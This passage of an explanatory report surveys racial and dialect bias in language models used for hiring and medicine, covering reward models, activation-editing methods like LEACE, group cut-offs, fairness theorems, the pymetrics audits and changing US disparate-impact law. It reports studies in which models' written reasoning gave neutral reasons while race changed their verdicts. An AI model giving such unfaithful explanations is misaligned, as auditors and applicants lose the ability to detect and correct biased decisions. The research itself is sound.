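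A reward model could pass bias into verdicts in the same way. In the panel example, feedback has to raise the chance of a yes for Black applicants with strong summaries from 48% to 80%. If the reward model produces that increase for files with Black names but scores "yes" and "no" equally when the letter is in dialect, applicants who write in dialect stay at 48%. If it gives "no" the higher score, their chance falls below 48%. This is an inference, because neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang scored verdicts about people.

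The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is also mixed. Mire and colleagues repeated part of their test on 2,365 texts that people had written in African American Language, with human translations into mainstream English. Six reward models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. These texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score. But in an earlier check of the rule-based translations, speakers of African American Language rated texts from one of the two translation tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models' scores for those translations may partly reflect awkward writing.

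Yang tested ten newer reward models on reasoning problems written in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer for both versions. Most models showed some preference for one dialect, but which one depended on the task. On average, they gave higher scores when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in African American English, though all the effects were small. This tested the dialect of the question, while Mire and colleagues mainly tested the dialect of the reply. A developer can't assume that a reward model will mark down African American English or rely on it to correct an existing bias.

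Reward models can also show racial bias when race is stated. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports such bias when short demographic labels were added to the text. The bias appeared in every type of model tested, which suggests that the models learned it from the human preferences in their training data.

### When "black" is also a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why a model can pass direct tests of racial bias but fail indirect ones. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts in two formats. In explicit prompts, the model stated how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In implicit prompts, it paired the words itself.

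After post-training, the share of biased answers to explicit prompts fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but on implicit prompts, the share of answers that paired "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 0% on the explicit prompts and 50% on the implicit ones, where it has to pair each word with something.

Sun and colleagues argue that post-training made the model less likely to treat "black" and "white" as racial terms when the context was unclear, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias didn't apply. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by taking its internal representation of "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and inserting it into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The answer leaned towards colour with representations from the post-trained model, but only slightly towards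 race with those from the original model.

If the model is treating "black" as a colour, its answers may not be about Black people. English has many phrases in which black is bad and white is good, such as "black mark" and "white lie", and a model could learn the pairing from them. When the researchers made clear that the words were colours, the larger model scored 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, its score fell to 38.5%. A score below 50% means the model paired the negative words with white names more often than with Black ones.

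The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% is therefore weak evidence that post-training made the model more prejudiced against Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is reasonable for text that might offend a reader, but the test with names is closer to a hiring model's task of judging applicants.

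The results with names do support the other half of the explanation, that the correction depends on whether the model recognises race. The bias against Black people disappeared even though names don't state anyone's race and the task was still indirect. So feedback can correct bias triggered by some implied signals of race. Developers and auditors have paid attention to names for years.

Sun and colleagues then tried making the smaller model represent race more strongly, the opposite of methods that erase race from internal representations. They replaced its representations of "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". Its score on implicit prompts fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. Further training on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the words as racial lowered the score to 42.4%.

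The first result is better evidence for the explanation, because the replacement changed only how the model represented the two words. The training examples also included statements about racial disparities at work, so they could have taught the model to avoid stereotypes as well as to recognise race. That training reduced explicit bias too, from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers the researchers trained. But when they trained all the layers, the model gave no clear answer to 16.8% of questions on a separate bias test, up from 0.7%.

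### Training on dialect directly

Making a model recognise race may not be enough to remove dialect bias, since naming the dialect sometimes increased the bias. Barnhart and colleagues tried the more direct approach of including dialect in the feedback, using GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 of their preference examples into African American English. The model's associations shifted towards that dialect on average, but the general pattern remained. This isn't surprising, because the translated examples showed which answers were helpful or harmless, not that two people who write differently deserve the same judgement.

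Kondapally and colleagues applied that principle by training Llama 3.1 8B to give tweets in African American English the same ratings it had given the matching tweets in standard English. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between dialects narrowed for about half of the 12 traits. When it compared the two versions side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight, including intelligence and laziness. The training had used only ratings of single tweets, so even a correction aimed at dialect didn't carry over reliably to the comparisons a shortlisting model would have to make.

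## Removing race from a model's internal representations

Developers can also change a model's internal activations while it judges a case, without retraining it. If the model represents race in much the same way regardless of which details reveal it, one edit to that representation could correct verdicts that no one has reviewed.

A language model processes text in layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, has 18 layers, each with 2,048 activations per word. Race usually corresponds to a combination of many activations rather than a single one. For example, a weighted sum of activations might be high for applicants with white names and low for applicants with Black names, and later layers can use that sum to treat the two groups differently.

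Researchers call the list of weights a direction because they picture the activations as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the direction for race, they run the model on two groups of texts that differ in race and little else, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

### How the edit works

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, built an edit of this kind from invented decision scenarios in which names signalled race. At each layer, they calculate the average activations for the white-named cases, *W*, and for the Black-named cases, *B*. They then scale the difference:

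*d* = (*W* − *B*) / (*σ* + 0.0001)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of each activation, so activations that vary a lot for other reasons count for less. The small constant prevents division by zero. Dividing *d* by its length gives *u*, a direction of length 1.

The next step finds the neutral midpoint between the two groups:

*m* = (*W*·*u* + *B*·*u*) / 2

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. For each new case with activations *v*, the edit then moves the case along *u* until it reaches the midpoint:

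*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

Karvonen and Marks apply this at every layer and every word, and do the same for gender.

Suppose a toy model has only two activations, each with a standard deviation of 5, and their averages are (5, 4) for white names and (1, 1) for Black names. The difference between the averages is (4, 3). Dividing it by the standard deviation gives (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1. With these as weights, the weighted sums for the two averages are 6.4 and 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9. The table shows one application under two names.

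| | Activations before | Weighted sum | Activations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name | (6, 6) | 8.4 | (2.4, 3.3) |
| Black name | (2, 3) | 3.4 | (2.4, 3.3) |

Later layers now receive the same numbers for both versions, so they can't treat the two differently. But the edit removes everything that lies along the direction, whether or not it concerns race. A slightly better application under the Black name, with activations of (2.8, 3.6), would also end up at (2.4, 3.3), so the improvement would have no effect on later layers.

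The choice of the midpoint also matters. Suppose half of each group deserves a place, but a model of the panel that uses only race scores white applicants at 50% and Black applicants at 30%. If the model computes the log-odds of a yes from an applicant's position along the race direction, moving everyone to the midpoint gives both groups a score of about 40%. This treats the groups equally but scores both too low. Moving everyone to the white average would give both groups 50%. As with reweighting, the developers have to decide which group the panel misjudged.

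### Results on realistic job applications

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on real information technology résumés, changing the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In a simple version of the task, the four open models they tested showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates.

The gaps grew when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Across all the models and settings, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps in three commercial models were about as large after the researchers deleted inclusive language from Meta's description, so such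 language doesn't seem to be the reason.

Small changes to the task also had hard-to-predict effects. With Meta's description, the commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The edit reduced the gaps in the open models to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. This is a strong result because the directions came from short invented scenarios and still worked on real résumés and for different companies. A gap close to 2.5 points would still matter, since it is slightly larger than the average gap Kline and colleagues found among large American employers.

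The cost in general ability varied by model. Karvonen and Marks measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

| Model | Points lost through the edit | Score without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% |

Moving cases to the midpoint limited the damage. When the researchers set the weighted sum to zero instead, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

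They also tested whether the edit works when no name reveals race. They removed identifying details from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. The college alone produced a gap in favour of Howard and Morehouse candidates, and the edit removed most of it.

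A college can indicate prestige and academic focus as well as race, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. Their best evidence that the models were responding to race is that an edit using a direction derived from names also removed the effect of colleges. This supports the idea that one edit can cover several signals of race, although they didn't test dialect.

### Biased verdicts with neutral explanations

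A simpler safeguard would be to have the model explain each verdict and check the explanation for signs of race. Karvonen and Marks tried this on commercial models in settings where the verdicts showed a significant gap. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender as a factor in the written reasoning.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at length before answering, recommended Black candidates and women for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing only the demographic signal changed the decision, and the model's reasoning contained no acknowledgement of this.

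The researchers suggest that the type of task matters. Someone solving a hard math problem needs the intermediate steps, but a résumé contains enough strengths and weaknesses to justify either verdict. If a model trained on the panel's verdicts rejects a deserving Black applicant for "limited leadership experience", the file may well support that criticism. A reviewer would have to submit the same file under a white name to find out that the criticism wasn't decisive.

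In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found the same problem in medicine by changing a model's internal representation of race. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as thousands of features, few of which are active at once. One feature in Google's Gemma-2 models responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Ahsan and Wallace strengthened this feature while the model read hospital notes and judged whether each patient might become belligerent.

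The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by 9 points at most. The models usually named the patient's race, because the prompt required it, but none of their explanations gave race as a reason. Because the intervention was so strong, the results are poor evidence of how biased the models normally are, but they show that race can change a verdict without being given as a reason.

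### What linear erasure guarantees

The edit by Karvonen and Marks is practical, but there is no proof that it removes all trace of race. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) had already worked out what such a proof would require for linear classifiers, which make predictions from a weighted sum of activations. They proved that no linear classifier, trained in the usual way, can do better than a constant guess at a person's group if and only if all the groups have the same average activations.

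LEACE is the smallest edit that achieves this. For two groups, its formula reduces to:

*v*′ = *v* − *t*(*W* − *B*)

The number *t* measures where a case lies between the two averages, accounting for how the activations vary and correlate. It differs by exactly 1 between the average white case and the average Black case, so the edit makes the two averages equal.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that the common method of deleting a direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations are uncorrelated and have equal spread. Otherwise, some of the difference can remain. If the second activation in the toy model had a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 5, the scaled direction would tilt. The two versions of the application, originally 5 units apart, would still be about 1.7 apart after Karvonen and Marks's edit, whereas LEACE would bring them together. But LEACE requires labels showing which words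 carry the information about race, and Karvonen and Marks point out that such detailed labels often don't exist for modern language models.

Even after a perfect linear edit, a nonlinear function can still recover race. Suppose one activation is 0 for every white applicant, −1 for half of the Black applicants and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds, but squaring the activation reveals everyone's race. Language models can compute functions like this. The guarantee also covers only the data that developers used to fit the edit, and new cases may differ.

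Equalising the groups' average activations creates a further problem when race and the verdict are associated, as they are in any biased set of verdicts. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that either the activations then lose all linear information about the verdict, or race remains readable among people who received the same verdict.

For example, suppose a model scores the applicants the panel shortlisted 10 points higher, on average, than rejected applicants of the same race. The panel shortlisted half of the white applicants, which adds 5 points to their average, and 30% of the Black applicants, which adds 3 points to theirs. The two averages can match only if Black applicants score 2 points higher, on average, than white applicants who received the same verdict.

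That offset is desirable in the panel's case because 40 of the rejected Black applicants deserved a place. It would be a mistake if the verdicts were accurate and the groups really differed. LEACE therefore has the same weakness as classic reweighing, which can hide real cases of illness in a minority group.

He and colleagues also propose a version that equalises averages separately within each verdict or diagnosis. They tested it and ordinary LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays, trying to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving signs of a collapsed lung. After ordinary LEACE, the tube seemed well hidden when all patients were checked together, but it could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost. It would be the wrong choice for the panel because it treats the association between race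 and the recorded verdicts as legitimate, and so preserves the panel's bias.

### Whether the bias comes back after more training

An edit can also lose much of its effect when developers train a new classifier on the edited activations. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies and measured how much its success at identifying members of a profession differed between women and men. Erasing gender from the activations reduced their measure of this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction.

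They leave open whether a whole network trained under such an edit would learn to encode the protected attribute nonlinearly. Research on other concepts gives some reason for concern. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that traces of an erased concept can remain and grow back during further training, even on unrelated material. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) studied image generators that could no longer draw guns. Further training restored some of that ability, though a modified erasure method held up through 600 training steps.

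Those methods changed the models' weights, and neither test involved race. Karvonen and Marks's edit runs each time someone uses the model, so more training wouldn't delete it. But training could change which direction represents race, and the old edit would then no longer remove the right one. Developers would need to find the direction again and repeat the paired tests after every update.

### Why an earlier edit failed on a bulleted list

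Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a similar idea. They had Gemma 2B and a small Llama model judge invented applicants. Instead of comparing averages, they searched for a set of directions along which replacing one applicant's values with another's changed the verdict in the same way as swapping the names. To remove bias, they then gave every applicant the average values along those directions.

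Removing race from Gemma's internal representations reduced its bias by 57% in university admissions and 38% in hiring, as measured by comparing verdicts on the same qualifications across four racial groups. Directions found in one admissions format were then tested in other settings.

| Gemma's acceptance rates | White, before and after | Black, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original format | 62.0% → 57.5% | 49.8% → 62.8% |
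| Hiring | 70.5% → 70.8% | 60.8% → 70.0% |
| Admissions, as a bulleted list | 44.3% → 3.8% | 37.3% → 5.3% |
| Admissions, with race stated | 18.8% → 68.8% | 57.0% → 76.3% |

The edit carried over well from admissions to hiring, but in the original format it replaced a 12-point gap in favour of white applicants with a 5-point gap in favour of Black applicants. When the same information appeared as a bulleted list, the edited model rejected almost everybody. When race was stated, the edit narrowed the gap considerably, but averaging all the activations at that layer worked about as well, so little of the improvement was specific to the race directions.

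Nguyen and Tan conclude that these models represent race differently in different settings. The bottom row supports this conclusion, since Gemma favoured white applicants when only names signalled race but strongly disfavoured them when the application stated race.

The method may also have removed more than race. It deleted 500 directions, almost a quarter of the dimensions available, at the last word of the prompt, where the model is about to answer and so is likely to hold information about how to answer. Deleting 500 random directions at the same point made Gemma reject every applicant in the original format. Karvonen and Marks used one direction for race at each layer and averaged over all the words, which probably included less unrelated information. Their models were also several times larger, so we can't tell from comparing the two studies which difference mattered.

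### Tests in medicine

Medical tests have been less encouraging than the hiring results. When Ahsan and Wallace asked a Gemma-2 model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced the share to 64%, and switching off its internal feature for Black patients reduced it to 46%.

The method did much less when the models judged notes about individual patients. The researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into the same note and measured how far each version pushed the model towards "yes". Switching off every feature that seemed related to race had no effect on the gap between the two versions in three of five tasks. For uterine fibroids, it narrowed the gap from 0.51 to about 0.46 on the model's log-odds scale. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four tasks but overcorrected in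 the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes. A feature that responds to both race and cocaine use is hard to remove without losing medical information. But they edited one layer in most tests and never more than five, and they used a different method from Karvonen and Marks, so the poor results may not apply to every kind of edit.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) identified another difficulty in three open models, where explicit racial labels and indirect clues, such as a patient's language or country, activated partly different units. The researchers asked the models to guess patients' race from indirect clues, then reversed selected units in cases where the models guessed wrong. Reversing units linked to explicit labels eliminated each model's most common wrong answer, but reversing units linked to indirect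 clues left some of those errors. This experiment did not directly test diagnosis or treatment.

Evidence on gender supports the same conclusion. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, found that changing a single gender word altered up to 53.5% of a model's answers about a disease for which gender was irrelevant. Two existing methods of editing activations corrected only 3 and 19 more answers than they made wrong, out of thousands.

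### When awareness of race reduces bias

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a Llama model represent the words "black" and "white" more clearly as racial terms, which is the opposite of erasure. Both results can be right, because race can push a model's verdict in one direction and can also trigger a correction that the model learned in post-training.

Suppose a model subtracts 1 from the log-odds of answering yes when a letter is in African American English. Suppose also that post-training has taught it to add 1 whenever it represents the applicant as Black, which depends only on the applicant's name. Developers then move every applicant's representation to the midpoint of the race direction.

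| Applicant | Chance of a yes before | Chance of a yes after |
|---|---|---|
| White name, standard English | 50% | 62% |
| Black name, standard English | 73% | 62% |
| Black name, African American English | 50% | 38% |

The edit removes the second applicant's unjustified advantage, but also the only thing offsetting the third applicant's dialect penalty. The edit would appear completely successful in a test that used only names, because such a test would not measure the dialect penalty.

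Erasure therefore works when the bias depends on the model's representation of race, as it apparently did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. Greater awareness can help when the bias has another source and the learned correction depends on recognising race. Sun and colleagues' word-pairing task fits that description, since the model could link "black" with bad things through the colour alone. If dialect also shifted the model's representation of applicants along the race direction, erasure might remove part of the dialect penalty, but none of these studies tested that.

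A more selective edit might avoid the conflict. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features that linked race and gender to particular professions in Gemma-2 9B, and the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. They conclude that the bias came from task-specific mechanisms rather than from recognition itself. However, removing some features in education tasks increased the overall bias.

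The effect of an edit may also depend on the layer. Sun and colleagues found that strengthening the representation of race had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. Developers could try leaving race readable in early layers and removing its influence on the verdict in later ones, though these experiments didn't test that combination. They would need to check any such edit with paired tests on both names and dialect. If the gap for names closes while the gap for dialect widens, the edit has removed a useful correction along with the bias.

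## Adjusting scores and thresholds by group after training

Developers can also leave a biased model unchanged and correct its answers, either by adding to one racial group's scores or by giving each group its own cut-off. They don't have to retrain the model or see inside it, so an organisation can correct a model it bought from someone else.

A model that learned the panel's verdicts from race alone scores white applicants at 50% and Black applicants at 30%. In odds, that is 1 to 1 and 3 to 7, so multiplying Black applicants' odds by 7/3 closes the gap. On the log-odds scale, this means adding:

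ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

Blum and Stangl's reweighting uses the same factor before training. If the cut-off is 50%, adding 0.85 to Black applicants' log-odds has the same effect as lowering their cut-off to 30%.

Like reweighting, the correction works when the model is given strong and weak summaries. The scores of Black applicants with strong summaries rise from 48% to 68%, above a 50% cut-off, while the scores of those with weak summaries rise only from 12% to 24%.

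### What a group cut-off cannot change

Adding the same amount to every Black applicant's log-odds does not change how the model ranks them against one another, so it helps the right people only if that ranking is already correct.

Suppose that half of the Black applicants went to college H, and that all 40 applicants the panel wrongly rejected were among them. A model trained on the panel's verdicts learns to penalise graduates of H. The panel rejected both the 40 deserving graduates of H and the 50 undeserving applicants from other colleges, so the labels give the model no evidence that the first group is better. Because of the penalty, the model ranks the first group below the second. The developers then lower the cut-off until half of the Black applicants get through.

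| Black applicants | Number | Shortlisted by the panel | Shortlisted after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| College H, deserving | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| College H, undeserving | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Other colleges, deserving | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Other colleges, undeserving | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Selection rates now match at 50%, but all 40 new places went to undeserving applicants, and the people the panel wronged are still out.

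### Cut-offs that equalise errors

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave the standard method for choosing cut-offs by group. They objected to equal selection rates because an organisation can achieve them by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as the table illustrates. They proposed equalising error rates across groups instead.

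The method needs only each person's score, group and correct answer. For each group, the developers calculate the shares of deserving and undeserving people who would be accepted at each possible cut-off. Under equal opportunity, they then choose one cut-off per group so that deserving people have the same chance of being accepted in every group. Among the combinations that achieve this, they pick the one whose mistakes do the least harm overall.

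Equalising both kinds of error is harder, because the model may predict better for one group than for another. Suppose that 80% of deserving white applicants and 20% of undeserving ones have strong summaries, while the figures for Black applicants are 70% and 30%. No pair of simple cut-offs gives both groups the same error rates unless the organisation accepts or rejects everyone. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising some decisions. If the organisation rejects a random one in six white applicants with strong summaries and accepts a random one in six with weak ones, its acceptance rates for deserving and undeserving white applicants also become 70% and 30%.

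The lottery makes decisions about white applicants worse without improving any decision about Black applicants. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an organisation that wants better decisions must then improve its predictions for the group it predicts worst. That is a reasonable incentive for a lender that can afford better data, but it does little for a deserving applicant who loses the lottery. Equal opportunity avoids most of this problem.

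The rules were tested on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt. The table compares a hypothetical lender's profit under each rule with the most the lender could make.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

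With a single cut-off for everyone, Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white borrowers who would have repaid. When the cut-offs were set so that each group qualified at the same rate, Black borrowers who would have repaid became more likely to qualify than their white counterparts.

The lender can run this test because it eventually learns who repaid, but a panel's verdicts provide no such check. If developers treat the verdicts as correct, a model that copies the panel exactly makes no errors in either group. It therefore satisfies both of Hardt and colleagues' rules, and their method would leave all 40 wrongful rejections in place. They also warn developers to choose a reliable target and say that its measurement may be biased. For a model trained on verdicts, that warning matters more than the choice between the two rules.

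Knowing the correct answers isn't enough to tell why a score differs by race. A credit score might differ because it uses a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home, or because it uses income, which predicts repayment and also differs by race. Hardt and colleagues constructed an example of each in which race, score and repayment are related in exactly the same way. No test based on those three variables alone can distinguish the two cases, although many people would call only the first one discrimination.

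### Why fair scores and equal errors conflict

Organisations often want scores to be calibrated, meaning that among people of any race who score 80%, about 80% deserve a yes. Without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason to read the same score differently for different groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration generally conflicts with treating deserving people of different races alike.

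Three fairness conditions can all hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the same share of each group is deserving. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that deserving people have the same average score in both groups, and that undeserving people do too.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group that is deserving, *x* the average score of its deserving members, and *y* the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to *p*, so:

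*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*

Rearranging gives:

*y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so is the left side. The right side is the odds that a member of the group is deserving, so it differs whenever the shares of deserving members differ. The only way to avoid this contradiction is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the left side is undefined.

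The next table shows the conflict in two groups of 100 people. In both groups, people with a strong summary have an 80% chance of being deserving and people with a weak one have a 20% chance, so the scores are calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with strong summaries | 50 | 20 |
| People with weak summaries | 50 | 80 |
| Deserving people | 50 | 32 |
| Average score of deserving people | 68% | 50% |
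| Average score of undeserving people | 32% | 24% |
| Deserving people rejected at a 50% cut-off | 20% | 50% |
| Undeserving people accepted at a 50% cut-off | 20% | 6% |

A deserving person in group B is more than twice as likely to be rejected as one in group A, although the scores mean the same thing in both groups. Lowering group B's cut-off would reduce this gap, but the organisation would then accept people from B who are less likely to be deserving than some people it rejects from A.

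Kleinberg and colleagues use the theorem to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Its critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and its defenders replied, also correctly, that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

In the panel example, half of each group is deserving, so the theorem creates no conflict. But developers who trust the verdicts will believe that 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants are deserving, and may conclude that some unfairness is mathematically unavoidable. Checking calibration against the verdicts would also make the right correction look wrong, because adding 0.85 raises Black applicants' scores to 50%, while the panel shortlisted only 30% of them.

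### The American ban on group cut-offs

American employers mostly can't use this method. In the 1980s the federal employment service scored job-seekers on an aptitude test against others in their own racial group and passed the results to employers. Congress ended this with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids using race to adjust scores, set different cut-offs, or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests.

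Adding 0.85 to Black applicants' log-odds is an adjustment of that kind. Congress had aptitude tests in mind, but a model that scores job applicants would probably count as an employment-related test. The ban doesn't mention bias in the test, so an employer can't easily defend the adjustment by showing that the original scores were unfair.

The same Act wrote disparate impact into the statute, so an employer can be liable for a test that disadvantages one racial group without good reason. An employer therefore has to change or replace a biased test, because adjusting the results isn't allowed.

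### How pymetrics corrected its models

The hiring company pymetrics tried to do this at scale. Its applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model compares their play with that of an employer's existing staff. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the process based on their 2020 audit of the company's source code and documents.

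For each job, the company collected game results from 50 to 100 employees whom the employer rated as high performers, and used these as positive examples. A sample from the company's database of players stood in for the applicant pool. The model learned to tell the two sets apart, so in effect it learned from the employer's past decisions about whom to hire and whom to rate highly. Racial bias in either decision could affect the model too.

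Race was never an input. The company used it only for testing, on a separate set of more than 10,000 players who had volunteered their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group. It searched for a combination of game measurements that predicted well with little difference between groups, and it required every model to pass the four-fifths rule. This rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978 and uses the impact ratio:

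impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The panel's ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, so it fails. A model that shortlisted 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants would just pass, even if it still rejected 20 deserving Black applicants. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote company documents saying that when models were equally valid, staff chose the one with the least estimated bias. Some models may therefore have done better than the rule required.

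This approach is legally safer than a group cut-off because one formula scores everybody, although race influenced the company's choice of formula. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code worked as described. They also tried to get a biased model past the test using manipulated employee data, and failed. The company funded the audit through a university grant paid in advance, and four of its employees co-authored the paper. More importantly, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and didn't examine the company's checks on real applicants.

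### What the overall figures hid

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection, because employers with thousands of applicants for a job were unlikely to look further at anyone the model didn't recommend.

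Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which is above 0.8, and the company's researchers had earlier found a similar result. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to be explained by chance. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

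An invented vendor with two jobs shows how this can happen.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 0.60 |
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 240 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 440 of 800 | 0.91 |

Pooling the two jobs hides the problem in the finance job, and the warehouse job doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance. American guidelines therefore apply the test to each job separately. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's official example appears to pool data from different positions and employers.

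The study doesn't establish why models that had passed the company's test did worse in use. One likely reason is that the test used a balanced set of past players, while each job attracts its own mix of applicants. pymetrics' *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) acknowledges that the applicant pool can greatly affect the results, and says the company checked frequently after deployment. Clients could also choose other cut-offs, so the study's cut-off of 0.5 won't always match the one an employer used.

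The study also does not show that the rejected applicants deserved a recommendation, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability or later performance. They could compare selection rates but not error rates. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and many lived outside the United States. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, claims that such tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the evidence. Showing an increase would require knowing whom the same employers would have chosen without the software.

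A shared vendor can also repeat one model's mistakes across employers, whereas a biased human panel affects only the people who apply to it, and they can try elsewhere. The company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and some employers shared the same model. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them, more than independent decisions would produce.

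### Disparate impact in American law now

Job-by-job ratios matter legally only if someone enforces the law on disparate impact, and the federal government is withdrawing from enforcement. A 2025 executive order directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to remove disparate impact from its enforcement work. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that this makes it difficult for the agency to pursue cases of unintentional discrimination by hiring technology.

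In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the department would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related and require claimants to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Under that reading, an employer would usually not be liable for using a model that learned a panel's bias without anyone intending it.

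The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, and the 1991 statute is still in force. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a reply from former agency leaders, who argue that Supreme Court decisions over many years have let the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact operate together. They add that the department relies heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

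The four-fifths rule may also lose its official status. The federal personnel office dropped the 1978 guidelines containing the rule from its regulations on 31 July 2026, though NT Lakis, a law firm, expects little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines and projected a final decision in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

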